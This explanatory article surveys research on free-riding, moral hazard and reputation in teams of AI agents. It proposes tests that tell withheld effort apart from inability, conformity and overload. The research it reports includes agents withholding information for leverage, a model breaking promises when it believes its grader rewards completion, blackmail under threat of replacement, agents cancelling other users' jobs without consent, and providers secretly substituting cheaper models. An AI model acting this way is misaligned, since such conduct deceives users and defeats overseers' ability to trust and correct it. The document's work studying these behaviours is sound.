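# Reputation and Incentives Against Free-Riding in Teams of AI Agents

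## Free-riding, effort and reputation among AI agents

Free-riding means contributing less to a joint result than one could while still benefiting from what the others contribute. The problem is familiar from public goods and group projects, and it now also occurs in teams of AI agents, as people increasingly split a task among several of them. An AI agent is a system, here usually built on a language model, that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal. The operator is the person or organisation that assembles the team and judges its combined output. If the operator looks only at that output, an agent can do less than its share without anyone noticing. Human labour markets deal with this partly through reputation, by using records of who did well to decide who gets the next job. Whether reputation also works for AI agents depends on what, if anything, makes them put in more work.

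In a software repair team, for example, a planner reads the bug report and decides what to change, a coder writes the patch, and a tester tries to break it. The operator only runs the patched program to see whether it works. Effort here means any work that improves the output but takes computation and time, and that an agent could skip. Instead of tracing the fault to its cause, the planner can reword the bug report and present that as a plan. The coder can suppress the error message without checking every function that depends on the one it changed. The tester can rerun old tests and report a pass instead of writing new ones for unusual inputs. The operator will not notice an omission by one agent if the bug was easy or the other two agents were thorough. If the patch fails, the operator cannot tell from the failure alone which agent was responsible.

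### Why equal sharing discourages work

Suppose four agents share a result equally. An agent that supplies one unit of effort gives up 4 and adds 10 to the result. Its share of the 10 is 2.5, so working would leave it 1.5 worse off. It therefore does not work, even though the team as a whole would have gained 6.

Each agent does better by not working, whatever the others do. If all four work, each ends up with 10 − 4 = 6. If one stops, the result falls from 40 to 30, and the idle agent gets 7.5 while the other three end up with 7.5 − 4 = 3.5 each. If all four reason this way and stop, they all get nothing.

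In general, a worker withholds effort that would benefit the team whenever αΔY < c < ΔY, where ΔY is what the effort adds to the result, c is its cost and α is the worker's share. With these numbers, an agent needs more than 40% of the result for effort to be worthwhile. Two agents splitting the result evenly would both work, because each would gain 5 from an effort that costs 4, but three would not, because each would gain only 3.33. A team the size of the repair team is therefore too big. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, takes this comparison from Bengt Holmström's 1982 theory of teams and tests it on language models. The paper is motivated by cases like the tester's, where verifying a claim or flagging a risk uses computing time and mostly benefits another agent.

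### Hidden action

The operator cannot observe an agent's effort directly and has to infer it from a result that also depends on luck and on other agents. This hidden action creates an incentive problem that economists call moral hazard. If effort were visible, the operator could pay for it, and the sharing rule would hardly matter.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, use a gold mine to illustrate how pay affects effort when the owner cannot see how hard the miner works. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds; otherwise the mine yields $500. On a flat wage the miner shirks, and the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only for a $2,000 find, makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

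The paper claims that AI teams have the same structure, with a principal who delegates (a human or a supervising model) and agents who know things the principal does not. Its first premise is that agents receive information specific to their subtask, such as their own instructions, tool results and intermediate reasoning, which does not reach the principal automatically. Its second is that keeping the principal fully informed would be difficult. A human may need longer to check the work than to do it, while a supervising model can hold only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose track of details in long inputs. The principal therefore lacks some information relevant to the task. If the agents' goals also conflict with the principal's, the outcome will fall short of what the principal intended. Economists call this shortfall agency loss.

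Rauba and colleagues also distinguish hidden action from hidden type. A tester that skips its tests after getting the job is an example of hidden action. In a case of hidden type, the tester was never any good, but the operator could not see this when choosing it. The resulting problem is called adverse selection. A performance record might help with either hidden action or hidden type, in different ways.

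The premises about information look sound, though an operator of software agents is better placed than the mine owner because it can log every file an agent opens and every command it runs. It usually lacks the time to read the logs, however. The premise of conflicting goals is weaker. Rauba and colleagues support it mostly with experiments in which models deceived people or resorted to blackmail, some of them under threat of replacement, and this behaviour is very different from a tester running too few tests. They anticipate the objection that agents may not be rational maximisers, and reply that the assumption is more natural for language models than for people because developers train the models to optimise objectives. That may be true, but Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, found that several capable models withheld information when helping had no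 downside for the helper and the instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, and no incentive explains the withholding. Rauba and colleagues would like researchers to adapt reputation, among other mechanisms, to AI teams, which requires knowing what reputation would act on.

### What it means for an agent to care about reward

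In the equal-sharing example, the 4 and the 2.5 might stand for a human worker's tiredness and pay. For an AI agent, they could stand for at least three things, which behave so differently that evidence about one is of little use in understanding the others.

The first is the provider, the organisation that supplies the agent and bears its running costs. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) model an agent's utility as the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task, and acknowledge that this partly conflates the agent with its provider. Their preliminary evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed a drop in its performance on complex engineering tasks to two design changes: letting the model choose how long to think and setting the default effort to the middle of the range. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen take this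 as support for treating agents as profit-maximisers. It seems better evidence about companies, because people at the provider chose the default, partly for speed, and the agent then did less work for everyone who left the setting alone.

The provider's incentives depend on how it charges. Under a flat subscription, it makes more profit by using less computation. Under payment per token (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write), the agent earns more by padding its answers, and *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that the provider can also gain by quietly running a cheaper model. The hidden action then includes the choice of model as well as the level of effort. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a customer who pays for a model with 405 billion parameters and receives one with 70 billion. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025)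 describes how a provider could report that the word "Damascus" took four tokens when it took two. It is hard to establish how often any of this happens because customers can't see what the provider does. Payment by results would help, but judging results costs money and the judgements are noisy, so a provider may run the expensive model and still get a poor mark, as *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) notes.

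The economics of reputation applies most directly to this provider route. The provider is a firm with revenue to lose, so it has a reason to raise the default if a bad record leads to fewer future jobs.

Training can produce free-riding even when no agent weighs effort against reward. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts its internal weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner and a reasoner that take turns at mathematics problems. Both run on the same weights with different instructions, and every turn receives the same training signal, which depends on the final answer. To measure each agent's contribution, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one step and recorded how much its predictions for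 the next step changed. Before training, both agents' steps influenced what followed. After training, the reasoner had much less influence than the planner and often returned blanks or repeated what the planner had written. The pair's score on a standard set of problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4. Adding an instruction against trivial replies brought it to 75.6.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of this laziness to the training formula, which divides the signal from each run by its number of turns. If a four-turn run and an eight-turn run both succeed, each turn of the shorter run gets twice the weight, and runs in which one agent contributes nothing tend to be short. They claim the same bias for failed runs, but this is less clear, since a larger update should then mean a larger penalty. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it. They use "lazy" to describe a habit that training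 reinforced, rather than a choice the reasoner made by comparing a 4 with a 2.5.

A shared reward does not always lead to free-riding. A survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists free-riding among five recurring failures. But *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective signal, with no individual credit, and lets the agents learn their roles. It also cites older work on the video game StarCraft in which training on the team reward alone performed as well as methods that estimate each agent's contribution.

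Training can also leave a model with something closer to caring about reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model that reward has merely shaped from one that represents its grader, the process that scores it, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. To tell the two apart, they took intermediate versions of o3 from a training run without safety training and trained copies of each on documents that made opposite claims about the grader. A late version broke an explicit promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%. So beliefs about reward can change behaviour, and in this run their effect grew as training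 went on. Whether a model would treat the keeper of a performance record as a grader is an open question. If it doesn't, the record can affect its behaviour through training only if someone feeds the record back into that training, because marks alone don't change an agent whose weights stay fixed between jobs.

That leaves the prompt, the text an agent receives when it starts work, where an operator could write that good work will bring more jobs. The direct evidence on this approach is discouraging. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, made written offers of money to 23 models on eight tasks from experimental economics and found no detectable effect. But this is a weak test of effort, because the models solved half the tasks nearly perfectly anyway and some of the others, like counting zeros in a large table, were probably too hard for many of them regardless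 of effort.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when the work serves an outcome they prefer. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, and each model's choices gave a consistent ranking. They then set writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. Pieces written for a high-ranked outcome beat pieces written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The models were able to do better, since pieces written after a plain exhortation to perform well won 76.8% of their comparisons, with a clear gain in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. However, the outcomes were things like lives saved in some country, and none involved the model's own future work.

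Malenfant's experiment comes out differently. Two agents each face a choice with a hidden unsafe option, which only the partner can reveal. In the cleanest version, a script plays the partner, the team's success is worth 1 in total, and an agent that looks up its partner's hazard pays a fee k and forgoes 0.35 in local reward. An agent that maximises its own payoff should therefore help only when its share of the team's success exceeds 0.35 + k. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost exactly that, never helping just below the threshold and always helping just above it. Nemotron-3 Ultra switched nearly as sharply. Fable 5 still helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping was against its stated interest, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, although both models identified the action with the higher payoff every time when asked. Fable 5 did not help unconditionally, though. In the full game with no scripted partner,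 its rate of helping dropped from 55.6% when the fee was zero to 5.6% at a fee of 0.15.

Models followed Malenfant's payoffs and ignored Belotti's dollars, plausibly because the payoffs were part of the task and the dollars were only a remark about it. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found a similar pattern. Incentives that only restated an objective in words had almost no effect, while the ones that did have an effect were built into the task's reward structure. Games with built-in payoffs can produce free-riding. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), where a group has to fill a common pool, most models contributed less as the generous Grok 4.20 took more of the seats. Some only stopped contributing once the pool was full, but GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the start. These results suggest that an operator's mention of reputation in the prompt will probably do little unless the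 agent's record has consequences within the task it is given.

### Selection, and what a reputation is

A record of past work can also improve a team without changing how any agent behaves, because the operator can use it to choose better agents. Suppose past jobs show that one tester catches nine bugs in ten and another catches six in ten. Hiring the first raises the quality of the patches, even if neither tester can respond to incentives. This is selection, which addresses the problem of hidden type, whereas the three routes to effort address hidden action. If patches improve after an operator starts keeping records, the agents may be working harder or the operator may be picking better ones. Only a comparison that holds the team's membership fixed can separate the two effects.

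A record is stored evidence of an agent's past performance. Its reputation is what others believe about it because of that record, when the belief affects how they treat it. An agent whose log no one consults has a record but no reputation. An established agent has a record long enough to leave little doubt about its ability, like a tester that has made several hundred repairs. A newcomer has little or no record, so its ability is uncertain and each job can change others' opinion of it substantially. Among people, this difference affects motivation as well as hiring, because someone still building a reputation has a reason to work for it (economists call this career concerns). For a language model, it affects hiring straight away, but it affects motivation only if one of the three routes is open.

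## How to tell free-riding from other failures

If the tester in the repair team passes a patch that later breaks, its record gets worse, and the operator may want a different tester next time. But the broken patch alone doesn't show that the tester was free-riding, which would mean it could have done more and didn't. The tester may have been unable to write the test that would have caught the bug. It may have found the bug but conformed when the planner and the coder both called the patch sound. Or its user may have told it to get the patch out by noon, which conflicts with testing thoroughly. The remedy depends on the cause, since a bonus for thoroughness won't help if the tester can't write the test.

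### The order of the tests

All of these causes can leave similar logs, so the operator has to change one thing at a time and rerun the job. It makes sense to change nothing in the first rerun, because some failures are chance, and an operator who issued a warning before a successful rerun would credit the warning. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, each acting for a different user, that had to place one food order or make one booking together. One user made a specific request, such as wanting only a side dish, and the run succeeded if the result honoured it. When failed jobs were rerun unchanged, 45.5% succeeded with Claude Opus 5 and 30.3% with Claude Sonnet 5.

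The operator should also check that the agent was running and had received what it needed. In the same experiment, an agent could check out before a teammate's request had entered its context, the text it works from. Someone had sent the ordering agent the request in 94–99% of the completed runs, but it was in that agent's context at checkout in only 47–67%. Agents honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it was in context and 19–36% of the time when it was not. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the share of failed jobs that succeeded on a rerun to 73.1% for Opus 5 and 62.3% for Sonnet 5. Letting only a team leader check out was no better than an unchanged rerun. It would therefore have been wrong to blame many of these failures on the ordering agent ignoring its teammates.

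Silence can mislead in the same way. In a simulated clinic that Paliskara and colleagues also built, the software retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. This happened in 118 of the 120 runs in which agents based on GPT-5.6-terra could not message each other, and 75 later calls went unanswered because the software had already retired the agents being called. Something had gone wrong earlier, when those agents returned empty replies.

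If these checks don't explain the failure, the operator can give the agent the same job alone, with everything it would otherwise have needed from its teammates. If the agent still fails, then probably either it lacks the ability or its provider has switched it to a cheaper model without saying so. If it succeeds, the operator can try changes to the team one at a time: having software handle the teammates' side of an exchange, removing the teammates' opinions from what the agent reads, or giving every agent the same priorities. The change that restores the result suggests what caused the failure.

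An operator can also test whether an agent withholds effort because it benefits from doing so or only out of habit, which it can learn from training on a shared reward. The operator changes how much the agent gains or loses by making an effort, then checks whether its effort changes.

### Automating one side of an exchange

Yadav and colleagues, who found that capable models withheld information for no gain, designed their experiment to separate unwillingness from inability. Ten agents, all running on the same model, play for 20 rounds. The game contains 100 pieces of information, and each agent starts with its own set. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes and at no cost. A sender keeps its own copy. A finished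 task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, and every agent has instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

The best policy is to ask every holder for every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task once it is complete. A script that followed this policy finished 204 tasks on average, which serves as the ceiling. A low score can mean that the agents did not answer requests, asked badly or failed to submit. To find out which, the researchers ran two more versions of the game. In one, software sent all the requests and left the replies to the model. In the other, software answered every request truthfully and left the asking to the model. The scores below are percentages of the ceiling, averaged over five runs.

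| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |

o3 could clearly ask for information and submit tasks, because it came close to the ceiling once software guaranteed the replies. Perfect requests did not help it at all, so the trouble was on the replying side. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more from automated requests, which means that they answered well and lost more of their points by asking too little.

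The agents' private notes from each round support this reading of o3. A keyword search found explicit withholding or talk of leverage in 39.3% of o3's notes, and in none from Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although agents in this game lose nothing by sharing. As Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, such notes may rationalise a choice instead of causing it, but they fit the low rate of replies.

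The diagnosis of o3-mini is much less convincing. Yadav and colleagues group it with o3 as a model that fails to cooperate, yet in normal play it answered 94.6% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes matched the search. Its score fell by two thirds when software took over the asking, which should have made its work easier. Each round, the software asked every listed holder for every missing piece, so the agents had far more messages to handle. The share of ready tasks that o3-mini submitted also fell, from 95.4% to 60.7%. An agent with a ready task already has all the pieces, so withholding can't explain this drop, and overload seems more likely.

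Overload may also explain part of o3's result. In normal play it submitted only 44.6% of the tasks it was ready to submit, but it submitted all of them when software handled the replies. Operators using this test should therefore keep the number of messages about the same, or at least check whether the agent also starts to neglect its own work.

Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first was a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent truthfully, a tenth of what a task earned. It nearly tripled o3's output, from 34.4 tasks to 100, and raised o3-mini's by 19.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.1% and Sonnet 4 lost 4.7%, both within the noise. This fits the earlier finding that models respond to payoffs within a task. However, the bonus was possible only because the software tracked every transfer.

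An explicit protocol told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks. It raised output by 82.6% for o3 and 25.3% for o3-mini, but by only 5.9% for Sonnet 4 and 2.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the paper's summary, instructions help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that lack willingness. GPT-5-mini does not fit this pattern, because Yadav and colleagues classify it as unwilling, but it gained 99.3% from the protocol and 74.5% from the bonus. An order to send what others request can change willingness as well as skill, so which remedy works is weaker evidence about the cause than the automation test.

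Hiding the other agents' progress had mixed effects. Output rose by 22.1% for o3 and 29.4% for o3-mini, barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fell by 15% for Sonnet 4. The researchers took this as a sign that seeing others' progress makes some models competitive, while other models use the information to coordinate. But the experiment also removed public notices and each agent's memory of its own private notes, so o3 may have improved because it could no longer read its earlier plans to bargain.

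### When free-riding pays

o3 withheld information without any reward for doing so. Public-goods games show how models behave when holding back does earn them more. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play one for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent receives e tokens and puts some number c into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor α, and the N members of the group share it equally, so agent i receives

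π_i = (e − c_i) + α(c_1 + … + c_N) / N.

Here e was 20 and α was 1.6. With all seven agents in one group, each token an agent contributes returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to that agent. If everyone contributes all 20 tokens, each ends up with 32, compared with 20 if no one contributes. But a single free-rider among six full contributors ends up with about 47, while the others end up with about 27.

Before contributing, each agent also chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or fining one another. Each token bought a reward of 1 or a fine of 3. The software changed the agents' displayed names every round, so no agent could build a reputation, and the prompts gave the agents no goal.

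The researchers called an agent a free-rider in any round in which it gave 5 tokens or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini free-rode 69.3% of the time and o1-preview 51.4%. For o3-mini the rate was 7.2% on its low reasoning setting, zero on medium and 29.5% on high. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B never free-rode. Llama chose the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time and gave 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people gave in the experiment on which this one was modelled. o1-mini chose sanctions only 28% of the time. One of its explanations was that, without sanctions, giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. This is free-riding in the economic sense, but it's hard to call it disobedience because no one had given the agent another goal.

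The o1 and o3-mini models are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning does not lead to cooperation and may undermine it. Even in their own data, though, o3-mini's free-riding did not rise steadily with more reasoning. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini on its high setting each come from a single run. All the models date from early 2025 or before and have since been replaced, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

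Later tests found that other differences between models matter more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation in that game ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company behind a model predicted cooperation better than the model's size, generation or reasoning capability did. From one small model to the next, OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. These games have two players and no common pool, so the percentages don't carry over to teams. Even so, the results make it unsafe to infer an agent's willingness to cooperate from how well it reasons or how its predecessor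 behaved.

Affonso's data also suggest testing whether an agent keeps working when its choices can no longer have consequences for it. When the players knew that a game would end after ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in round nine but never in round ten, when the other player could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. An agent that stops working in this situation was probably working for the consequences, so a performance record could motivate it.

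Like reasoning training, training models to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences or other rewards can reduce contributions. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven small open models before and after such training. In a public-goods game where each contributed token returned 0.8 to the giver, the models contributed 59.8% of the time before this training and 42.2% after it. When the return fell to 0.4, the rates were 57.2% and 31.4%, so the drop in return reduced contributions more in the trained models. Extending the visible history from two rounds to forty also lowered the trained models' cooperation by about 11 percentage points across six games, compared with about 1 point for the earlier versions. An operator who shows agents long records of one another's behaviour may therefore see less cooperation, although these models have at most 8 billion parameters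 and the largest current ones may react differently.

Changing the payoff is a good test for free-riding only if the wording stays the same. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT models all contributed more to a public good when the multiplier was higher, as expected if they were responding to incentives. Contributions also fell over ten rounds, often more steeply with Vietnamese instructions than with English ones. The payoffs were identical in both languages, so incentives alone can't explain the difference.

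### Loafing or conformity

People often put in less effort as their group grows, which psychologists call social loafing. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, claim to have measured something similar in language models. They asked a model to find an identification number by linking three facts scattered through a long system log. A wrong number, presented as a preliminary guess, always appeared at the start. They also told the model that a team of named AI auditors would evaluate its answer. When there were two or more auditors, they added that the auditors had all agreed on the wrong number.

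The experiment covered 22,500 runs, using three models, 25 combinations of auditors, and 100 texts from each of three benchmarks (GAIA, SWE-bench and Multi-Challenge). The benchmark texts served only as background to the log task. Without auditors, GPT-5.4 found the right number in all the GAIA and SWE-bench runs and in 98% of the Multi-Challenge runs. With two auditors, its accuracy fell to 43% on GAIA, 23% on SWE-bench and 9% on Multi-Challenge. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell less, to 59% on GAIA and Multi-Challenge and 83% on SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy stayed at 100% on GAIA and SWE-bench and at about half on Multi-Challenge, with or without auditors.

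Accuracy also depended on which auditors the prompt named. On GAIA, Gemini's accuracy was 64% with five auditors from its own model family, 80% with five GPT auditors and 87% with a mixed panel. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 also did worse with its own family, scoring 29% with five GPT auditors and 47% with five Claude auditors. But on GAIA it did better with its own family, scoring 62% with GPT auditors and 43% with Claude auditors. Shehata and Li's summary that panels from the same family do more damage therefore doesn't hold for every task. The order of the names also affected accuracy. On GAIA, GPT-5.4 was right 37% of the time when the prompt listed Claude before GPT and 61% when it listed GPT first.

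These effects are large, but it is doubtful that they show loafing. The researchers invented the verdicts without running any auditor, so the model had no team whose work it could rely on, only a false statement that others had settled the question. They argue that a model in a real team also sees its teammates' contributions as text in its context. That is a fair defence if the subject is how models react to a consensus, but it does not show that the reaction is a reduction in effort.

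Shehata and Li define the "loafing rate" as the share of runs in which the model adopts the wrong number. They did not measure effort directly, for example by counting computation or steps taken. They also assume, as an axiom, that accuracy falls as social pressure rises, and then use lower accuracy to show that one set of auditors exerts more pressure than another. Under this assumption, almost any difference in accuracy counts as a difference in pressure, even one that might come from the order of words in a prompt.

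The study's own controls suggest conformity. In eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, a single auditor with no stated opinion changed accuracy by no more than 4 percentage points. Accuracy collapsed when the prompt said that two auditors agreed. GPT-5.4 also continued to do much of the work. On SWE-bench, another model rated how fully GPT-5.4 cited the three facts, on a scale up to 5. The average fell from 4.94 without auditors to 3.40 with two, a much smaller drop than the one in accuracy, from 100% to 23%. In many runs, then, GPT-5.4 seems to have found the evidence and reported the auditors' answer anyway. The lower rating may reflect some loss of effort, or the model may just have written down less of its reasoning.

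GPT-5.4's results on Multi-Challenge look more like loafing. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt announced a single auditor that had endorsed nothing, and it adopted the wrong number in only 7% of the runs. It may have left the work to the auditor. But Sonnet 4.6 missed about half of these items even with no auditor, so the background conversations may have drawn the models away from the task. Telling these explanations apart would require announcing auditors without verdicts and counting how many facts the model looks up.

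Falling output per agent isn't enough to show loafing either. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) describes output per member in a team of N as N^(t−1), relative to one member working alone. In debates between language models, t was at most 0.13, so four agents achieved at most about as much as 1.2 agents working separately. In three datasets on human groups, t ranged from 0.49 to 0.90, so four people achieved as much as 2.0 to 3.5 working separately. Bertalanič and Fortuna decline to call the agents' result social loafing. The agents' answers were highly correlated, with estimates between 0.56 and 0.85, and an agent that repeats its teammates' mistakes adds little however hard it works.

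Measurement errors can also exaggerate the effect of team size. When Yadav and colleagues doubled their teams from ten to twenty agents, they reported that the share of ready tasks submitted by Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 99.8% to 73.2%. But 73.2% matches the number of finished tasks divided by 400, the nominal maximum for twenty agents, rather than by the number of ready tasks. The ten-agent team scored 80.5% on that measure, so the decline was modest.

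### Agents that serve different users

An agent can also do less for the team because it is doing what its own user asked. Its log may then show nothing wrong. Paliskara and colleagues studied this with up to five recent models in 77 scenarios where several users drew on one scarce resource. They compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages.

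In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers needed more computing jobs done overnight than their shared budget allowed. Teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result with Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5, compared with 7% and 2% without messages. Coordinators achieved 64% and 32%. A larger share of members stayed idle in larger teams. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once, but in teams of sixteen only 10% and 25% did.

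An agent that never acts looks a lot like a free-rider, but it is unclear what it would gain, because it does nothing for its own user either. In the experiments, low scores in larger teams were also more closely associated with tokens spent on unfinished jobs than with how many agents took part. With a leader told to rank the jobs by value, the Claude teams of four and eight users did better than the coordinator. It seems that no agent had taken responsibility for dividing the budget until then, and the teams did better once one had.

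More active agents did not always behave better. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, with a Claude model judging consent. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a record based only on the team's output would favour agents that override their teammates.

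The conflict was easier to resolve when four users wanted their code merged before a release deadline. Teams delivered 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinators. Both teams reached 97% when they had a leader, a shared order of priorities and an instruction to drop the last item. The agents had already been able to do the work, but each had been trying to get its own user's code merged.

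In the simulated clinic, an agent for an urgent patient had to move a routine appointment to make room and then rebook the displaced patient. When the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70.2% of the time and the coordinator 84.6%. Missing information explained only some of the teams' failures. For 80% of the patients that the Opus 5 teams failed, some agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57% of cases the agent handling the patient had them at its last action. The agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of displacing someone.

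The agents had probably misjudged which patient took priority, rather than avoiding the extra work of moving an appointment. Clearer instructions told them to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, and both models then did better than the coordinators. The instructions achieved this without adding any reward or making the work easier.

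Comparing the team with a coordinator can't by itself show that conflicting instructions caused the failure, because the coordinator reads every request in one place and so avoids communication failures as well as conflicts. A more informative test is to keep the team as it is and give all the agents the same priorities. If they then do the work, neither inability nor a lack of reward was the main obstacle.

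The table below sets out the tests by symptom. Several causes can operate at once, as they may have done in o3.

| Symptom | Test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| A job fails in some runs and succeeds in others | Repeat it several times without changes | Chance, if unchanged reruns succeed about as often as runs with a remedy |
| An agent is silent or ignores a message | Check that it was running and had the message in context before it acted | A delivery or software failure, if it was shut off or the message came late |
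| An agent does poor work in a team | Give it the same job alone, with all the information it needs | Inability, if it still fails |
| Teammates wait for information that an agent holds | Automate the requests, then the replies, and keep the number of messages similar | Withheld effort, if only automated replies help; overload, if the agent also neglects its own finished tasks |
| An agent finds the right answer but reports its teammates' answer | Remove the teammates' verdicts from its context | Conformity, if accuracy recovers |
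| Output per agent falls as the team grows | Count the work each agent does and compare the agents' answers | Loafing, if each agent does less of the work it could do; redundancy, if the agents work as much but repeat one another |
| Agents override one another, or no one divides a shared resource | Give the whole team one order of priorities | Conflicting instructions or unclear responsibility, if the result improves |
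| A capable agent skips costly work | Change the cost or reward and keep the wording the same; see what it does in the last round | Free-riding for gain, if its effort follows the payoff; habit, if it does not |

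## Measuring and rewarding each agent's contribution

If an agent's effort depends on its reward, the operator has to decide what to reward. Often the operator sees only the team's finished output, which limits what any reward rule can achieve. Bengt Holmström proved this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the theory behind Malenfant's experiment. An operator that can measure each agent's contribution has more options, but measuring it requires extra runs or access to the model's internals, and still misses some valuable work.

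### Why sharing out the whole result fails

In the earlier example, each of four agents could supply an effort that cost 4 and added 10 to the result, but an equal share was too small to make this worthwhile. Unequal shares don't help, because the result is 40 if all four work and 30 if one stops, and the operator cannot tell which one stopped. To keep all four working, the operator must pay every agent at least 4 less when the result is 30 than when it is 40. That would reduce total pay by at least 16, but the result falls by only 10. If the operator always pays out the whole result, at least one agent therefore loses less than 4 in pay by stopping, and is better off doing so.

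With two agents, the losses would need to add up to only 8, so sharing can work. Holmström's theorem rules out even this case when agents can choose how much effort to supply, not just whether to work.

1. Let Y be the result, e_i the effort of agent i, c_i(e_i) the cost of that effort and s_i(Y) the agent's payment. The payments use up the whole result, so s_1(Y) + … + s_n(Y) = Y, whatever Y turns out to be.
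2. The team as a whole does best if agent i keeps adding effort until the last unit adds as much to the result as it costs: ∂Y/∂e_i = c_i′(e_i).
3. Agent i does best for itself by stopping when the last unit adds as much to its own payment as it costs: s_i′(Y) · ∂Y/∂e_i = c_i′(e_i).
4. The two stopping points coincide only if s_i′(Y) = 1, which means that agent i receives the whole of any small increase in the result.
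5. This would have to be true of every agent, so one more unit of output would raise the payments by n units in total. But the payments add up to Y, so they can rise by only one unit. With two or more agents, this is a contradiction.

These steps assume that pay changes smoothly with the result, but Holmström's theorem also covers rules with sudden jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. Agents may still work under these rules. With equal shares in a team of n, each agent stops when its last unit of effort adds n times what it costs, so the loss gets worse as the team grows.

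The contradiction disappears if someone outside the team may keep part of the money. Suppose an outsider pays each of the four agents 10 when the result is 40, and pays nothing when it is lower. An agent that stops working saves 4 but loses 10, so it works. When everyone works, the outsider keeps nothing, so the threat of withholding pay costs the team nothing. Holmström concluded that an owner's main function in such a team is to make this threat possible, whereas earlier economists had seen the owner mainly as a monitor.

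An operator can do the same by refusing to pay for a patch that fails. But an agent that expects a teammate to idle has no reason to work either, because the result will miss the target anyway. Bad luck can also leave hard-working agents unpaid. Whoever keeps the forfeited money also profits from failure. In the example, the outsider could secretly pay one agent 15 to stop working. The agent would end up with 15 instead of 6, and the outsider would keep the other 15 instead of nothing. An operator that needs a working patch is less likely to try this than a middleman who has resold the job.

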